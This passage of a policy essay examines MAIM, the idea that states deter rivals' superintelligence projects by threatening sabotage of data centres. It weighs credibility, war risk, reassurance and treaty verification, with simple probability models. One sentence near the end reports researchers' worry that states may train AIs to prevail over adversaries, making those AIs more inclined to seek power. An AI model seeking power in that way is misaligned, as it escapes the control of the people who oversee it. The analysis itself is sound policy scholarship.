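Hendrycks and Khoja think A can. Frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that B can't easily put them underground. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. B could protect itself, but only with time and money that it would rather spend on the race.

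Rehman and colleagues disagreed in the RAND essay *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Michael Mazarr, a co-author, restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The first is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection is strong against any plan to cripple a whole country's AI industry, but weaker against an attack on one project, which may depend on only a few sites. But B could move the project elsewhere, so A would have to be able to attack again. Barnett and Scher list the viability of repeated sabotage as an open question.

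Suppose B's project would take 24 months undisturbed and A attacks it every six months. If each attack erases one month of progress, B finishes after 28 months, and if each erases two, B finishes after 34. The attacks prevent B from ever finishing only if each one erases about as much progress as B has made since the last.

MIRI's David Abecassis expects delay of this kind, partly because developers can resume from an earlier version of a model. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects covertly. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. Such exercises are weak evidence because their results depend on what the organizers assume about sabotage. Abecassis also admits the sample is small.

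Defenses may also improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a large project could use its own AIs to find and fix security flaws, and that few cyberattacks have had a severe, targeted effect even in wars between capable states. A's threat would also weaken as better chips and algorithms reduced the number of big data centers A could attack.

A delay might still be enough for A. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that a large gap in capabilities would disempower a country, but that a rival reaching a particular threshold would not by itself. If A is seven months behind and delays B by seven months, it has closed the gap. If B sabotages A in return, the gap reopens and both projects are late. The delay then helps only if the two governments use it, for instance to make AI safer or to negotiate.

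### Would B lose more than it gains?

Rehman and colleagues also argued that halting an AI project is essentially as bad for a state as being sabotaged, because it loses the project either way. In the model, $L$ is then zero, so B should continue as long as it has any chance of success.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if B continues its project. B has to divert resources to protecting it. If A reserves its worst threats for the most dangerous methods, such as fully automated AI research, B has a reason to choose safer ones. And if B ignores warnings and refuses to negotiate, A learns something about B's intentions. These are good reasons to expect a slower and perhaps less reckless project, but they don't show that B would stop. Hendrycks and Khoja do think that a state expecting such a strong response would not pursue dominance regardless of the consequences.

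MIRI is less confident because a government will accept a delay if it expects superintelligence to bring permanent security and expects to be subjugated if a rival gets it first. A would then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which is far more dangerous than threatening the project. MIRI concedes that leaders are often risk-averse and might abandon a huge investment that they thought would probably fail.

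Suppose an attack has an even chance of defeating B's project, and B would lose as much from an attack as it would gain from success, so that $e = 0.5$ and $L = G$. The condition becomes $1.5c > 1 + u$. Even if B is certain to be safe once it stops, it will stop only if it thinks the chance of an attack on a continuing project is more than two in three.

### Would A risk a war?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that A's threat would be credible. Most governments regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centers as outrageous, so A would have to be very confident in a new and disputed theory before it acted. A's attack might also bring retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar American warnings to show that a vague threat can deter. But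 if such warnings have protected the American power grid, they might also protect American data centers from sabotage.

The earlier rule for when A should act assumed that action always works and carries no risk of war. Suppose instead that an attack has an even chance of working. Set the cost of a false alarm at 1, a missed breach at 9 and a war at 90, and let $w$ be the chance that an attack starts a war. If A is right with probability $p$, it should act only if

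$$4.5p > (1-p) + 90w.$$

| Chance that the attack starts a war | How sure A must be that B has crossed the line |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 1% | 35% |
| 3% | 67% |
| 5% | Even certainty is not enough |

One warning sign of the quality assumed earlier made A only 30% sure of a breach, which is too little to justify an attack if the chance of war is even 1%. Two independent signs made A 77% sure, which would justify an attack at a 3% chance of war but not at 5%. The result also depends on how bad A thinks a missed breach is compared with the war. If A thought they were equally bad, each a loss of 90, it would need to be only 12% sure to attack at a 5% chance of war.

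The dispute over credibility is therefore partly about what leaders believe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and calls it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless activity. But it also notes that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and suggests that a government might do so again if a rival's AIs were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

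Hendrycks and Khoja answer that A could begin with something far milder than a missile strike. Intelligence services already spy on rival laboratories, and military cyber units routinely prepare to disrupt a rival's technology. They argue that analysts in both countries know what is at stake. This makes mild, covert sabotage believable. A would carry out this kind of sabotage most readily, but it is also the kind most likely to cause only a short delay, so B has the least reason to fear it.

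### Data centers as targets in 2026

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States, according to The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). This shows that a state already at war will attack commercial data centers, but it is little evidence of whether a state would start a war with a nuclear power to destroy them. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) finds it plausible that rivals will target clusters of data centers that train and run military AI, and notes that Cold War planners kept lists of airfields and missile silos.

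The most direct discussion of American action against Chinese AI is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes recommends that American officials rehearse deciding when and how to block a Chinese project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks. He also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. At the same time, he calls for a diplomatic channel with China that has AGI on the agenda.

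Stokes includes strikes on Chinese data centers among the options to study, even before China has AGI. But the report calls them the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*. At an event in September, Stokes said American agencies should work out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. William Hartung, an arms analyst quoted by The Star, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centers over how China might use them in future.

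CNAS's own analysis weakens the case for a strike. CNAS finds that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, that China's AI community is less focused on AGI than Silicon Valley is, and that AGI might arrive without a single observable moment. So the United States could attack too early, or attack a project that would never have made China dominant.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that the United States has also not declared how it would respond if someone stole or sabotaged its own AI. Adversaries may therefore decide that an attack is worth the risk, and the US government would have to improvise its response.

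### Would B be left alone if it stopped?

B gains nothing by giving in to a threat if A is likely to attack anyway, so $u$ matters in the model as much as $c$. If the two are equal, stopping does not protect B, however frightening the attack would be.

MAIM makes this promise hard to give, because any rival that feels threatened may act and B cannot satisfy all of them. In the earlier example, five rivals watching an innocent project had a 41% chance of producing at least one false warning. If each warning led to an attack, stopping would be worthwhile only if B expected at least a 94% chance of attack if it continued. B would also still own its chips after stopping, and a suspicious A might attack those.

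B also has to worry that A will use the pause to build superintelligence itself. B would then have given up its project and might be dominated anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that no promise could remove this fear. Russia, for example, would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine whether the United States could make such an assurance believable. They identify two obstacles. A promise made today may mean little once AI has made the United States far more powerful, because the country would gain much more by breaking it. Its leaders may also change, or change their minds. A public promise puts a government's reputation at stake, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

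They are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain. B may doubt that A can become dominant, that dominance would last, or that A would use it to destroy B. A then only has to reduce B's fear enough to make war look like the worse option. This seems right, but the same uncertainty would make B less willing to stop its own project when threatened.

### Is the standoff stable?

MAIM compares least favorably with assured nuclear retaliation on timing. A country that relies on sabotage has to act before the rival project becomes too advanced or too well protected, whereas a country whose nuclear weapons would survive a first strike can wait to see whether a warning is real.

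| | Assured nuclear retaliation | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What A responds to | A nuclear attack | A belief that B's project is too dangerous |
| What A loses by waiting | Little, if its weapons survive | Possibly its last chance to stop B |
| Effect of A's response | Near-certain devastation | An uncertain delay |
| Effect of protecting the assets at risk | Makes it safer for their owner to wait | Gives rivals a reason to strike sooner |

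Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, which depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. The RAND essay warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks may be able to block the attack altogether, so each side has a reason to hurry its own project and to strike the other's early.

Hendrycks and Khoja object to this comparison, arguing that MAIM is meant to prevent an action, not avenge it, so it needs neither weapons that survive a first strike nor proof of who committed the sabotage. They are right that sabotage can stop a project anonymously. But they also want early, mild sabotage to serve as a warning, and B can't heed a warning if it doesn't know who sent it or why. Their objection also doesn't address the pressure to act early.

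That pressure grows if B moves its work to secret or well-defended sites, because A then knows less and has fewer mild options. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that missiles could become the only threat left, and that A might fire them at a data center because it wrongly believed B was training its most advanced system there. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening sites in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But B also has ordinary reasons to protect its models, such as keeping them from criminals and terrorists, and A can't easily tell whether that is why B is hardening a site.

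Other researchers want AI projects to be better protected. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, so that the country could ride out the transition to AGI without an all-out race. Mazarr recommends dispersing and defending AI facilities, and a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. This is good advice if the main danger is a mistaken attack, but if the main danger is B's project itself, A should not want that project to be well protected.

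Espionage adds another risk, because if B finds an intruder in a laboratory's network, it may be unable to tell whether the intruder came to read files or to prepare an attack. B might retaliate for sabotage that A never intended, or shut A out and leave it unsure what B is doing. Successful theft can also make conflict less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

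### The case for MAIM

The strongest arguments for MAIM compare it with what governments would do without it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a frightened state might attack with or without a doctrine, so they want warnings, known steps and regular talks instead of improvised violence. They think a secret, heavily defended race would be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more skeptical, but they agree that a race also raises the risk of nuclear escalation and say they cannot determine whether deterrence would raise it more.

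MAIM also does not require trust. A voluntary halt fails if B cheats and nobody can do anything about it. Under MAIM, A can keep its project vulnerable because B's is vulnerable too, and neither has to believe the other's promises about how it would use superintelligence. Both would probably move more slowly, which would give researchers time to make AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this especially valuable if a catastrophe or one country's dominance seems imminent. But they warn that states in such a standoff may train AIs to prevail over an adversary, which could make the AIs more inclined to seek power.

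Finally, threats may make an agreement easier to reach, because the risk of mistaken sabotage gives governments a strong reason to accept inspections. This is plausible, since fear of war has pushed rivals into arms control before. But fear can also make a government hide its projects, as Iraq did after Osirak, and the argument includes no reason why B would choose inspections over secrecy.

### Sabotage as the backstop to a treaty

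Suppose A and B first agree on a line and on inspections, and keep sabotage as a last resort against a state that crosses the line and will not stop. The conditions for deterrence are then easier to meet, even though the weapons are the same.

The line can come much earlier, such as at the large clusters of chips that MIRI would restrict. A would then have years to respond, and a delay of several months would give diplomacy and sanctions time to work instead of only postponing a finished superintelligence. Inspectors would give A better evidence than spies alone, and B's refusal to admit them would be a warning. A's threat would also be more credible, because other governments could see which promise B had broken.

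The largest gain is in reassurance, because B can show that it has stopped. In the earlier example, B must expect a 94% chance of attack if it continues for the threat to stop it. If inspections cut the chance of a mistaken attack from 41% to 5%, that threshold falls to 70%. A treaty also improves A's legal position. If B broke an obligation, A could defend proportionate sabotage as a countermeasure, as long as it fell short of force.

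Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They say minimal forms of MAIM need no treaty, but the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They still disagree with Mazarr about whether the threats should come first. Mazarr would begin with a promise not to attack, which reassures B but leaves A without a last resort if B cheats. A treaty could combine the promise and the threat by protecting each side's AI facilities from attack for as long as that side complied.

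Such a treaty would have its own weaknesses. The records that prove B's compliance would also help A choose targets, a conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. If A and B could each veto a finding against itself, A would still have to decide alone when sabotage had become the last resort. A might need secret access to B's systems to keep its threat ready, and B could discover that access and treat it as an attack. The drafters would have to decide whether preparing for sabotage is a breach, and any ban on it would weaken the threat meant to back the treaty.
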